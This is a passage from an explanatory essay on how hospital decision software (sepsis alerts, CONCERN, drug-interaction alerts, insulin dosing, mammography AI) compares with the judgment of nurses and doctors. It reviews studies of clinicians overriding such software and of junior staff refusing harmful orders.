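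The study can't provide a sensitivity for deterioration in general, because reviewers examined only the patients a nurse had flagged. If a nurse missed a deterioration and the patient got better on the ward, nobody counted it.

The study by Romero-Brufau and colleagues also can't show how much worry adds to an early warning score, because the nurses knew their patients' vital signs and the researchers did not calculate a score for the same patients. They inferred that nurses were using something more because the nurses' predictions were better than those of most published scores, but those scores came from other patients at other hospitals. A Dutch study that tested DENWIS prospectively on surgical wards is more direct evidence. According to Romero-Brufau and colleagues, it found that the indicators improved on criteria based on vital signs alone.

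Nurses' worry may also bring about the outcome it predicts. After a nurse's score rose to 2 or more during a shift, the nurse called a doctor or other senior clinician at least 93% of the time, and some of those calls presumably led to a transfer. But the clinicians came to the bedside in only 29% of cases when the score had risen to 2, and 43% when it had risen to 4.

All of this concerns nurses who think a patient is sicker than others believe. Someone who rejects a sepsis alert, as Melissa Beebe wanted to, thinks the patient is less sick than the software indicates. Very few patients on a ward are deteriorating at any given moment, so an unworried nurse will nearly always be right, but that is little evidence of how often the nurse would be right about the few patients the software has flagged.

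### Turning nurses' habits into a warning

A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to check on them more often. CONCERN, an early warning system that Rossetti and colleagues developed at Columbia University and elsewhere, uses this habit by looking for charting that is more frequent than usual or happens at unusual times. For example, a nurse who records a blood pressure at 3 a.m., when none is due until 6, probably has a reason, even if the reading is normal. According to CU Anschutz's *Nurses power AI model to improve care of hospitalized patients*, the system also uses nurses' notes and gives each patient a green, yellow or red score every hour that the whole team can see.

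*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* explains why this might help. Nurses already write their concerns in the record, for example in the comment fields beside vital signs, but colleagues rarely look there. Paper charts made these concerns easier to notice because a nurse could circle a number in red.

The trial of CONCERN ran in four hospitals from October 2020 to October 2022. Researchers randomly assigned 37 units to use it and 37 to continue usual care, and the two groups treated 60,893 patients in total. The trial excluded patients with do-not-resuscitate orders. In the units with CONCERN, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. After statistical adjustment, the risk of death was 35.6% lower and the risk of sepsis 7.5% lower.

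The trial team first reported that patients' stays were 11.2% shorter, but this year corrected the figure to about 4%, with a plausible range of 1% to 7% (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*). Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 24.9%. Since fewer patients died, it is more likely that staff moved sick patients sooner than that the extra transfers were needless.

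The CONCERN trial is the best evidence that nurses know something useful that the rest of the team is missing. The software measured almost nothing about the patients that nurses hadn't already noticed, and passing on what they had noticed seems to have saved lives. However, the trial compared CONCERN with usual care, not another score, so some of the benefit may have come simply from showing everyone a coloured warning. Rossetti is a named inventor on a patent application for the technology.

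Other predictive alerts have a weaker record. Yin and colleagues pooled randomised trials on wards outside intensive care and found that the odds of death with predictive alerts were 1.22 times those with standard care. The plausible range, 0.61 to 2.31, includes both a large benefit and a large harm. The calculation did not include CONCERN, because its trial mixed ordinary wards with intensive care.

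Rossetti has since presented a further analysis of 100 trial patients who had an unplanned transfer to intensive care before doctors confirmed sepsis. In 54 of them, the CONCERN score had risen during the previous 48 hours. Among those 54, each extra hour between the rise and the transfer was associated with 28% higher odds of death, and everyone who died had waited at least 36 hours. It is plausible that longer delays go with more deaths, but the size of the effect isn't believable, because a ten-hour delay would multiply the odds of death by about 12. Patients who waited longer may also have differed in other ways, since nobody assigned the delays at random.

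### Epic's sepsis model and the doctor's suspicion

CONCERN borrows from nurses on purpose. The first version of Epic's sepsis model seems to have borrowed from doctors by accident.

The outside evaluation that Bonnie Castillo cited, in which the model missed about two thirds of sepsis cases, dates from 2021. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, only 12% of the model's alerts were correct, and its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.63. This means that if we randomly choose one patient who develops sepsis and one who doesn't, the model has a 63% chance of giving the first patient the higher score. A perfect model would have a 100% chance, and a coin toss 50%.

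Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how well the model performed without the predictions it made after clinicians had begun to act. They recalculated the AUROC with progressively earlier cut-offs.

| Predictions counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
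| Only those before a clinician ordered a blood culture | about 0.53 |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 |

By the last row, the model performed slightly worse than chance. University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that the model was apparently picking up on tests and treatments that patients received after clinicians already suspected sepsis. The usual test of such a model hides this because it counts predictions made at any time before the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. 2 Minute Medicine reports that signs of treatment came before those criteria in 84.8% of cases, so the model still gets credit for repeating the doctor's suspicion.

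The study covered one medical centre, but doctors elsewhere had a similar experience. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The model's first version caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window, and its median warning time was zero minutes.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, then repeated the test with predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis. They counted sepsis as recognised when a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis).

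| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before clinicians' recognition | Alerts that were correct | Median lead over clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

The earlier cut-off barely reduces the second version's performance, so the criticism that the software only repeats what doctors suspect applies mostly to the first. That criticism is still relevant because, as of August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95, with 731 hospitals between them, used the second.

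The lead times are less impressive than they look. They cover only the patients whom the software caught, and at the alert threshold in the table, it misses 40% of cases. An order is also a late sign that a clinician has recognized sepsis. A nurse who suspects sepsis usually has to persuade a doctor before anybody orders antibiotics, and at the Mayo Clinic the clinician who took the nurse's call often didn't come. The second version uses nurses' charted assessments, so part of its lead over doctors' orders could come from what nurses had already noticed. Wong and colleagues did not test this. They also note that the alerts were live during the study and may have prompted some of the orders used to define sepsis cases.

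The choice of what to count matters as much as the cut-off. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 hospital stays. When they judged the second version of the model by each patient's highest score before sepsis, its AUROC was 0.86. When they judged every prediction separately, it was 0.62, and only 4% of high scores were correct. Judging each prediction separately is closer to the situation of a nurse deciding whether to believe the alert on the screen now.

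The second version also has a gap at the start of a visit. Following Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet. Between 9.8% and 30.1% of patients with sepsis had already met the criteria by then, so they had no reliable score in time and a clinician's suspicion was their only early warning.

### When the alarm repeats the clinician

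An alert based on what clinicians have already done can still be useful. A doctor learns nothing from a sepsis alert triggered by their own order for a blood culture, but does learn something new if the alert reflects a nurse's extra checks and the doctor hasn't spoken to the nurse.

Counting the same suspicion twice can lead a team to overestimate a patient's risk. Suppose that 2% of patients on a ward have sepsis, and that a nurse's worry and a software alert each have a likelihood ratio of 10. If the two are independent, a patient with both has about a 67% chance of sepsis. If the software raised the alert only because the worried nurse kept charting, the chance is still about 17%, the same as with the worry alone. A team that sees both the nurse's worry and the alert could easily assume the risk is 67% when it is 17%.

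How a hospital should treat a refusal depends partly on what triggered the alert. An alert based on fresh laboratory results is real evidence against a nurse's judgment that the patient is fine, but one triggered because a cautious doctor ordered a culture an hour earlier adds little to what the nurse and doctor already know. Bedside staff usually can't tell what triggered an alert, although a hospital could show them which inputs had changed most. A low score from a model like Epic's first version can mislead in the same way, because it may mean only that nobody has become suspicious yet.

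Software that depends on clinicians' attention also gets worse if hospitals use it to replace that attention. Rossetti points out that charting is informative only when nurses have some choice about it. If a hospital requires the same entries for every patient, or a device fills them in automatically, an extra check in the night no longer stands out. A hospital that cut nurses' hours because CONCERN was monitoring the patients would remove the system's main source of information.

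### What software notices first

Some models find warning signs that clinicians haven't acted on, without using the clinicians' orders as input. *Machine Learning Models for Analysis of Vital Signs Dynamics* describes one that predicted sepsis in intensive care four hours before the doctor decided to start antibiotics, using only three routine measurements. A computer can easily detect a slow, slight drop in blood pressure over eight hours, which a busy person would find hard to notice, especially across a change of shift. Epic's model also rescores every patient every 15 minutes, while a nurse with five patients is away from each of them most of the time.

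Clinicians seem to learn something from such alarms. *Deep Learning–Based Early Warning Systems in Hospitalized Patients* compared a period when a deterioration alarm ran silently with a later one when staff could see it. After a first moderate alarm on general wards, staff started oxygen for 9.6% of patients when the alarm was visible, up from 3.9% when it was silent, and ordered laboratory tests for 13.8%, up from 10.1%. If staff had already recognised these patients' decline, the alarm should have made little difference. Long stays also became less common on the wards, falling from 26.9% to 25.5%, but not in intensive care, where nurses watch fewer patients more closely. Other changes at the hospital between the two periods may have contributed, and more oxygen isn't necessarily better care.

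Often the best predictions combine both kinds of information. Children's Hospital Association's *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (2026) reports on models that used data from a child's first four hours in an emergency department to predict sepsis over the next 48 hours, with an AUROC above 0.92. Alongside vital signs, one of the most important predictors was the triage category, the urgency level that staff assign after a quick look at the child.

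The information available only to clinicians is shrinking. Rossetti expects "ambient" systems, which capture speech and sensor data in the room, to make records more complete. A patient's remark that she feels worse than yesterday could then reach a model without anyone typing it. *Promoting User Involvement to Foster Technological Citizenship in the Digitizing Healthcare Domain* describes researchers in the Netherlands testing a camera that watches patients after heart surgery for early signs of deterioration. The camera might eventually detect pallor or laboured breathing, which the BioButton at UC Davis could not, but it is still being developed.

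Even a complete recording would cover only what happened in the room. A nurse with a doubt can find out more by asking why the patient hasn't eaten or by pulling back a gown, which is how Adam Hart saw a dialysis catheter. Asking nurses for that knowledge may be the simplest way to get it into the software. Romero-Brufau and colleagues recommend adding nurses' worry scores to the medical record, where an early warning system could use them. Hospitals would be sensible to store the nurse's score separately as well, and to ask for it before the nurse sees the software's score, so that they can still tell when the two disagree.

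## How often clinicians' overrides turn out to be right

Most of what researchers know about overrides comes from prescribing. When a doctor orders a drug, the hospital's system checks the order against the patient's allergies, kidney function, age and other medicines, and shows an alert if it finds a conflict. The doctor can usually click past it. Researchers have reviewed thousands of these overrides to judge whether the doctors were right.

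### What an override rate counts

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of overridden alerts and reported override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The lower figure, from a three-year study of inpatients at a 793-bed teaching hospital, is doubtful because the study's abstract gives a rate of 73.3% for alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs.

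Even an accurate override rate doesn't show how often clinicians were right, so it can mislead a manager who uses it to look for bad decisions. One of the 23 studies covered six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Clinicians there overrode 97.1% of alerts about kidney function, and reviewers judged 87.5% of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. They overrode only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, but just 3 of the 21 overrides that reviewers examined were appropriate.

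*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined the 62 primary care clinicians who overrode drug interaction alerts most often at practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Reviewers judged 68.2% of their overrides appropriate, even though the practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts.

Clinicians often override an alert to put off a decision, not because they disagree with it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, but in 650 of those overrides the reason they chose was that they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Waiting may have been sensible in those cases.

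*Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts overrides by cause so that they can be used to train software. A clinician may know something the software doesn't, or may read the same facts differently. But a clinician may also be short of time, have to follow a local protocol, or lack the confidence to carry out a sound recommendation. For example, a nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on a particular heart failure drug might refer the patient to a cardiologist instead. That override is evidence about the nurse practitioner's training rather than the drug. The scheme is useful, but clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so a hospital would have to guess the cause from patterns in the data.

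Override counts can also be too low if a system logs only a physician's first response to an alert. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reports that many physicians accepted an alert and then placed the same order again, so the study counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override.

Override rates also depend heavily on how forceful the alerts are. At a hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the orders they flagged, warnings 54.2% and reminders 1%. Some of that gap presumably reflects how serious the problems were, but a hospital can clearly change its override rate without improving anyone's judgment.

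### What reviewers mean by "appropriate"

In the Boston study, a group with varied clinical expertise wrote criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and experience. Two pharmacists independently applied the criteria to each case, and a physician settled disagreements they couldn't resolve. An override might count as appropriate if the patient had already taken the drug at home without trouble, or was dying and needed it for comfort.

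The two pharmacists agreed in 92% of cases. Of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, only 11, including this one, reported a measure of agreement between reviewers, and it was high in all 11. This shows that reviewers could apply the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still have been wrong, since reviewers using the same flawed criteria will make the same mistakes.

The results vary greatly by type of alert. The table compares the teaching hospital's inpatients with the intensive care patients in Boston.

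| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate, inpatients | Overrides judged appropriate, intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% | not studied |
| Allergy | 96.5% | 83.4% |
| Drug interaction | 62% | 82% |
| Patient's age | 26.4% | 14.3% |
| Kidney function | 2.2% | 87.5% |
| All types studied | about 60% | 81.6% |

The kidney figures differ so much that clinicians' skill is unlikely to explain the gap. The Boston researchers attributed it to the alerts. Their hospital had spent years tailoring its old system's kidney alerts, then switched to a commercial system that raised about five times as many alerts of all kinds. Half of the overridden kidney alerts in the study concerned salts such as potassium and magnesium. The researchers considered these warnings clinically insignificant, so overriding them correctly took little skill.

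*High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* (Edrees, Amato and Wong, 2020) examined alerts for the most dangerous drug combinations, including some previously designated as hard stops, at an academic health center with a new record system. Clinicians could click past these alerts in the new system and did so 87% of the time. Reviewers judged only 1 of the 193 overrides appropriate, though such judgments depend on the test reviewers apply.

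*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports almost the same override rate, 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts at a large teaching hospital. But when pharmacists there reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases.

One group of reviewers found almost every override wrong, and the other found almost none worth correcting. Some of this difference arose because the alerts were different. Half of those at the teaching hospital concerned one pair of blood thinners, and in Boston such alerts often appeared because a doctor was replacing one blood thinner with the other. The reviewers also used different tests. The first group checked overrides against criteria written in advance, while the pharmacists decided whether to ask for a change to a particular patient's prescription. Under the criteria, an override that allows a prohibited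 combination is wrong even if the patient is better off with it, while pharmacists may let a risky order stand.

Edrees and colleagues found that 45.4% of the overrides they reviewed were appropriate, but their sample overrepresented the worst combinations. They reviewed every override of those combinations but only 371 of the 15,125 others. Of those 371, 68.7% were appropriate. Weighting the two groups by their actual sizes raises the overall share to roughly two thirds.

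### Being right without telling good alerts from bad

A clinician's overrides can usually be right even if the clinician exercises no judgment. In one hospital system, clinicians received about 42,000 alerts about kidney function in a year and overrode every one. Most recommended a different dose, and reviewers judged 90.5% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. A program that dismissed every alert would have done equally well. The clinicians were usually right because only 12.5% of the dose alerts should have appeared.

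This suggests a minimum standard for skill. Let *w* be the share of alerts that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong alerts that a clinician overrides, and *f* the share of sound alerts that the clinician overrides:

share of overrides that are right = (*w* × *c*) ÷ [(*w* × *c*) + ((1 − *w*) × *f*)]

If a clinician overrides every alert, *c* and *f* are both 1, and the share of overrides that are right is *w*. A clinician who can tell good alerts from bad will have a higher share than that. To find out whether clinicians can tell the difference, researchers have to review accepted alerts as well as overridden ones. The Boston study and the one by Edrees and colleagues reviewed only overrides.

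In the newest large study, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) counted 101,492 allergy alerts at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital in 2023, about 11 per patient who had any. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. Many of those overrides were probably right. Fewer than a tenth of the alerts involved the exact drug listed as the patient's allergy, and 70% were for a drug the patient had received before. For 52% of all alerts, the patient had received the drug even after the allergy was recorded.

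Clinicians hardly distinguished between mild and dangerous allergies. They overrode 98.5% of alerts where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. The most common reason they gave was that they had noted the interaction and would take precautions. But physicians told Masud and colleagues informally that they expect false alarms and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default, to get past them. The researchers recognise that habit could explain the high override rate.

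The reasons clinicians select when they override an alert are limited evidence of whether the override was right. "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons in the research that Poly and colleagues reviewed, and it could mean that the clinician had a careful plan or just wanted to close the window quickly. A record that the patient has received the drug before is better evidence, but it isn't proof, because it doesn't show how well the patient tolerated the drug.

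Clinicians' good results with medication alerts are therefore weak evidence of how they will do with better software. The clinicians in the Kenyan primary care trial, who rarely followed the AI's most serious alerts in full, may have been no worse at judging advice than the doctors in Boston. They received much better advice, so ignoring it was more often a mistake.

### Whether patients came to harm

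The strongest evidence that an override was wrong would be an injury that the alert had warned about. Only 5 of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review looked for such injuries, and all 5 found more of them after inappropriate overrides.

In Boston, reviewers who didn't know how an override had been rated checked whether the drug had harmed the patient. They found 16.5 possible or definite injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. This large difference suggests that the criteria identified real dangers. However, 52 of the 56 injuries were only possible, meaning that something else could have caused them. Most were changes in the heart's electrical tracing that raise the risk of a dangerous rhythm but that the patient wouldn't have felt. One patient with an abnormal tracing on admission had a cardiac arrest after a clinician added a sedating antidepressant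 to an HIV drug, and died a few days later. The reviewers thought the combination might have contributed.

The two rates and the total of 56 imply that about three quarters of the injuries followed overrides that reviewers had judged appropriate. An appropriate override was much less likely to be followed by an injury than an inappropriate one, but there were far more appropriate overrides. A doctor may reasonably accept a risk because the patient needs the drug, and some of those patients will be injured.

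Edrees and colleagues found a smaller difference. Among patients who received the drugs, reviewers identified harm after 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones. Even most inappropriate overrides were therefore followed by no identified harm.

These comparisons leave out what would have happened if the doctor had obeyed the alert. The Boston researchers counted only injuries of the kind that the alert had warned about. If a doctor overrides an allergy alert to give an antibiotic and the patient gets a rash, the rash counts against the override, even if the antibiotic also cures a dangerous infection. If another doctor obeys the alert and the infection gets worse, that patient is not included in a study of overrides.

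Each patient gets either the treatment the software recommended or the one the clinician chose, so researchers can't learn from a chart review how the other would have turned out. They can get around this by randomly assigning some clinicians to software that is much harder to override.

### A trial that nearly took the choice away

In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a trial of this kind that they and their colleagues began at two Philadelphia hospitals in August 2006. It concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic that Pablo Garcia received in a massive overdose. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. In an announcement from Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, Brian Strom called this one of the "very, very few drug interactions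 that have been shown to matter". The combination was therefore a strong candidate for a hospital to block.

Under the existing policy, a pharmacist phoned any clinician who prescribed the two together. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, mostly resident physicians, to keep getting those calls or to get a new alert that blocked the order.

The alert stated that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians ordering warfarin had to stop the antibiotic before the order would go through, or contact the pharmacy if they believed the antibiotic was urgent. They could also bypass the alert by entering that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular type of pneumonia, but they did so for only seven alerts. The researchers called the alert a "nearly hard stop" because overriding it was possible but deliberately inconvenient.

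The researchers counted a case as a success if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the blocked group, compared with 20 of 148 cases (13.5%) in the other group, where the software silently recorded when an alert would have appeared. The block's effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the groups still differed at the end.

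The researchers also checked every month for patients who had gone without a drug they needed, and found four in the blocked group:

- one waited three days for the antibiotic
- one, who was critically ill, didn't get the antibiotic to prevent an infection
- one waited a day for warfarin
- one waited three days for warfarin

The records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial early, after about six months. The board had originally been so sure the block would work that it questioned whether it was ethical to let half of the clinicians go without it.

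Only 52 patients in the blocked group had set off an alert, so about one in 13 of them had treatment delayed or missed. This is good evidence that removing an easy override can keep patients from getting drugs they need, even when the warning is sound and clinicians can still phone someone. But the trial measured orders rather than bleeding, and Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the block's benefits outweighed its harms. The board could see the four delayed treatments, but nobody could identify patients who had avoided a bleed because of the block, and preventing one fatal bleed might have justified many such delays.

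The ten-minute measure may also understate how well the phone calls worked. If a pharmacist called half an hour later and persuaded the clinician to change the order, the call would still have counted as a failure.

The wording of the alert may explain some of the delays. It made an exception for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic but not for those who urgently needed warfarin, and two of the four delays were of warfarin. The designers were guarding against a real danger and had thought about exceptions, but they seem to have missed this one.

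The hospitals went back to having pharmacists call. Penn Medicine reported in 2010 that about 300 patients a year still received both the antibiotic and warfarin, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. A hard stop on the combination can therefore block a sound order, while a hard stop on a dose like Garcia's almost never would, because no patient needs 39 tablets of that antibiotic at once.

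### Nurses who change the software's insulin dose

Intensive care nurses often give insulin by continuous drip and adjust the rate as the patient's blood sugar changes. In some hospitals, software recommends the rate and when to measure next, and the nurse can change the rate. This resembles the situation of a nurse asked to carry out a treatment more closely than a drug alert does.

*Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (Dubois, Van Herpe and colleagues, 2017) is the largest of these studies, a randomised trial with 1,550 patients at three hospitals in Belgium and the Netherlands. With the software, the typical patient's blood sugar was in the target range 67.0% of the time, compared with 47.1% when nurses decided the dose themselves. Dangerously low blood sugar was about equally rare in both groups, and death rates were also similar. The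 software called for more frequent measurements, which added to the nurses' work and may explain some of the software's advantage.

Nurses seldom overruled the software. They made 240 small changes and 147 large ones (at least one unit of insulin an hour). The trial's figures imply about 23,000 blood sugar readings in the software group, so if each produced one recommendation, nurses changed fewer than 2% of them. Dubois and colleagues describe only 14 of the 147 large changes as justified, but they may mean only that the nurse gave a reason in those 14 cases.

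The software's advantage was much smaller in Leuven, where it was developed from the hospital's own practice. Nurses there kept average blood sugar within the target range without it. This fits the general pattern that people add more when they are good at the task themselves. However, it doesn't show whether the Leuven nurses were better at spotting bad recommendations.

Two smaller studies show which way nurses deviate.

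| Study | Recommendations | Changed by nurses | Changed to less insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Glucose control in intensive care* | 3,285 | 59 (1.8%) | 54 of 59 |
| *Second pilot trials of the STAR-Liege protocol for tight glycemic control* | 194 | 23 (12%) | 15 of 23 |

In both, nurses mostly reduced the dose. In Liège, for instance, a nurse gave 3 units an hour instead of 6 and chose to measure again after two hours instead of three. Giving less and checking sooner is sensible when a nurse disagrees with the software but is unsure, because too much insulin can quickly cause brain damage or death, while slightly high blood sugar for another hour or two is usually much less dangerous. The earlier measurement also shows whether the nurse was too cautious. A nurse could therefore be wrong about the best dose in most of these cases and still be right to lower it.

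The first of the two studies, conducted in Graz and Zurich, also suggests that dislike of software doesn't always lead people to override it. In Graz, 31 of the 33 nurses who answered a questionnaire thought the system effective, compared with 2 of 18 in Zurich, but the two units didn't differ significantly in how often they overruled it. Nurses said that one of their main reasons for overruling it was feeling uneasy about the proposed rate.

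Nurses clearly overrule the software rarely and cautiously, but these figures don't show how often they were right, because none of the studies compared patients whose nurses overruled the software with similar patients whose nurses followed it. Good data also seem to be missing for emergency triage, where software suggests how urgently a patient needs care and a nurse can change the category.

### Radiologists who reject the software's reading

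Experiments with scans have an advantage over prescribing studies because the researchers know the right answer, so they can check the advice clinicians accepted as well as the advice they rejected. The mammogram experiment described earlier, with invented AI suggestions, allows a rough estimate of how often rejections were right. After the first ten scans, 28 suggestions were right and 12 were wrong. If very experienced radiologists correctly rated 82.3% of the scans with right suggestions and 45.5% of those with wrong ones, they rejected about five right suggestions and replaced between five and six wrong ones with the correct rating. At most about half of their rejections were therefore right, compared with at most about 30% for inexperienced radiologists.

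These figures are upper limits because a radiologist who rejects a wrong suggestion may choose another wrong rating. If the software were wrong about only one scan in 20, and the very experienced radiologists still rejected right and wrong suggestions at the same rates, at most about one in eight of their overrides would be right.

### Was Adam Hart right?

In Henderson, Hart refused to give a woman with low blood pressure the fluids that the sepsis protocol required. Sepsis protocols commonly call for about 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight within the first few hours, which is 1.8 litres for a woman weighing 60 kilograms. Healthy kidneys can get rid of the excess, but a patient whose kidneys have failed may have to wait for dialysis, so Hart's worry about the woman's lungs was medically sound.

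It is harder to show that the fluids would have harmed her. Low blood pressure from sepsis can be fatal, including in patients with kidney failure. A doctor might have given a small amount of fluid, checked her breathing and then decided whether to give more. The catheter was as unmistakable as Meehl's broken leg, but it didn't establish whether the fluids would harm her. Because she didn't receive the full volume, her case can't show whether it does dialysis patients more harm than good. To learn that, researchers would have to compare septic dialysis patients who received the full volume with similar patients who received less.

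The physician's decision to order dopamine supports Hart to some extent, because someone with more authority was also willing to avoid the fluids. But the physician had overheard Hart's side of the argument first, so this wasn't an independent opinion. Scientific American describes the complication as one that Hart believed could have happened, and doesn't report how the woman did afterwards. Even a full recovery wouldn't prove Hart right, since the woman might have recovered with the fluids too.

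I think Hart was right to hold back the routine volume until a doctor had looked at her. Waiting took little time, and he had a specific reason that anybody could check. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that his refusal saved her from serious harm.

This story may also have reached a magazine because the nurse was right. If a nurse refuses a harmful treatment and the patient stays well, the chart may show nothing unusual, so others learn of the success only if the nurse talks about it. A nurse whose refusal made a patient worse has little reason to call a reporter. Suppose that 27 of every 100 refusals are right, as in the invented example at the start, and that nurses are ten times as likely to tell a reporter about those as about the 73 mistakes. Nearly 80% of the stories would then be about a nurse who was right. A hospital's incident reports probably have the opposite bias,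 because people file them when something has gone wrong.

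## How hospitals have given staff the power to stop care

Nurses had to decide whether to follow dangerous orders long before any came from software. Hospitals have tried several ways to make it easier for nurses to object. Few hospitals have measured how much these efforts help patients, but their experience gives some idea of what junior staff need to be able to say no.

### A stranger on the telephone

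Charles Hofling and colleagues published the best-known experiment on nurses' obedience in 1966. According to JoVE, which publishes teaching material on scientific experiments, the researchers wanted to see how nurses would react if a doctor asked for something potentially harmful.

In one experiment, a man the nurses didn't know phoned 22 nurses on their wards and introduced himself as a doctor. He asked each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten and said he would sign the order when he arrived. The researchers had invented the drug, and the label on the box gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. Hospital rules also forbade nurses to accept such orders by phone. Twenty-one of the 22 set out to give the dose before an observer stopped them.

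The researchers also asked other nurses what they would do in the same situation, and nearly all said they would refuse. A hospital therefore can't learn much by asking its staff whether they would stop a bad order.

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* reports that only about half of the nurses who complied had noticed the dose was too high. Authority to refuse could not have helped the others unless they had first spotted the problem.

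In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson tried a similar test on 18 nurses, with very different results.

| | Hofling and colleagues | Rank and Jacobson |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Invented, so no nurse knew it | Valium, which nurses knew well |
| Could nurses consult colleagues? | No | Yes |
| Nurses who went along with the order | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

Rank and Jacobson changed both the drug and the nurses' chance to discuss the order, and they did so 11 years after Hofling's study, so nobody can say which difference mattered most. Get Revising's *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of study notes, credits the nurses' knowledge of the drug, while JoVE emphasises the chance to discuss the order. Either explanation is a problem for a hospital that wants nurses to challenge software. Adam Hart knew what a large volume of fluid does to someone with failing kidneys, much like the nurses who knew Valium.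 A nurse who has to act on an unexplained risk score is closer to the nurses told to give Astroten. Discussion may not happen either. Brooke Levitt had doubts about Pablo Garcia's tablets but didn't consult anyone.

Nurses' sense of responsibility may also matter. Krackow and Blass (1995), in *When Nurses Obey or Defy Inappropriate Physician Orders*, sent questionnaires to 500 registered nurses, asking about the last time they had carried out or defied an order they thought might harm a patient. Those who had complied tended to put more of the responsibility on the doctor. But they may have come to that view only afterwards, because it made complying easier to live with.

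### Nurses who could halt a doctor in Michigan

A central line is a tube that doctors insert into a large vein to give drugs and fluids. If bacteria travel along it into the blood, the infection can kill. In the mid-2000s more than 100 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan, adopted a programme to prevent these infections. It asked doctors to follow five steps:

- wash their hands
- cover the patient with a full sterile drape, and wear a sterile gown, gloves and a mask
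- clean the skin with chlorhexidine, a disinfectant
- avoid the groin as a site if possible
- remove lines that the patient no longer needs

A nurse watched the insertion with a checklist. Except in an emergency, the nurse could halt the procedure if the doctor skipped a step, and the doctor had to correct the mistake before continuing. The programme also gave each unit regular reports of its infection rate and a cart that held all the supplies.

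*An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham, Berenholtz and colleagues, 2006) compared infection rates before, during and up to 18 months after the change. It measured infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a line for one day). A US government summary, *Hand washing, barrier protection, and other procedures can reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections*, reports that the median unit went from 2.7 infections to none within three months. The average fell from 7.7 to 1.4 by the end of the study, a drop of 82%. The usually quoted figure of 66% comes from the researchers' statistical model. A follow-up, *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (Pronovost, Goeschel and Colantuoni, 2010), found that the lower rates lasted for at least another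 18 months.

The results are impressive, but the study had no comparison group, and infection rates might have fallen anyway as hospitals everywhere paid more attention to the problem. England later ran a similar programme, Matching Michigan, and its evaluators concluded that the fall in infections there was probably part of a wider national improvement. The Michigan units also changed several things at once, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from the nurses' power to stop a doctor. Most of it may have come from the carts and the infection reports.

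### Enforcing a protocol and defying one

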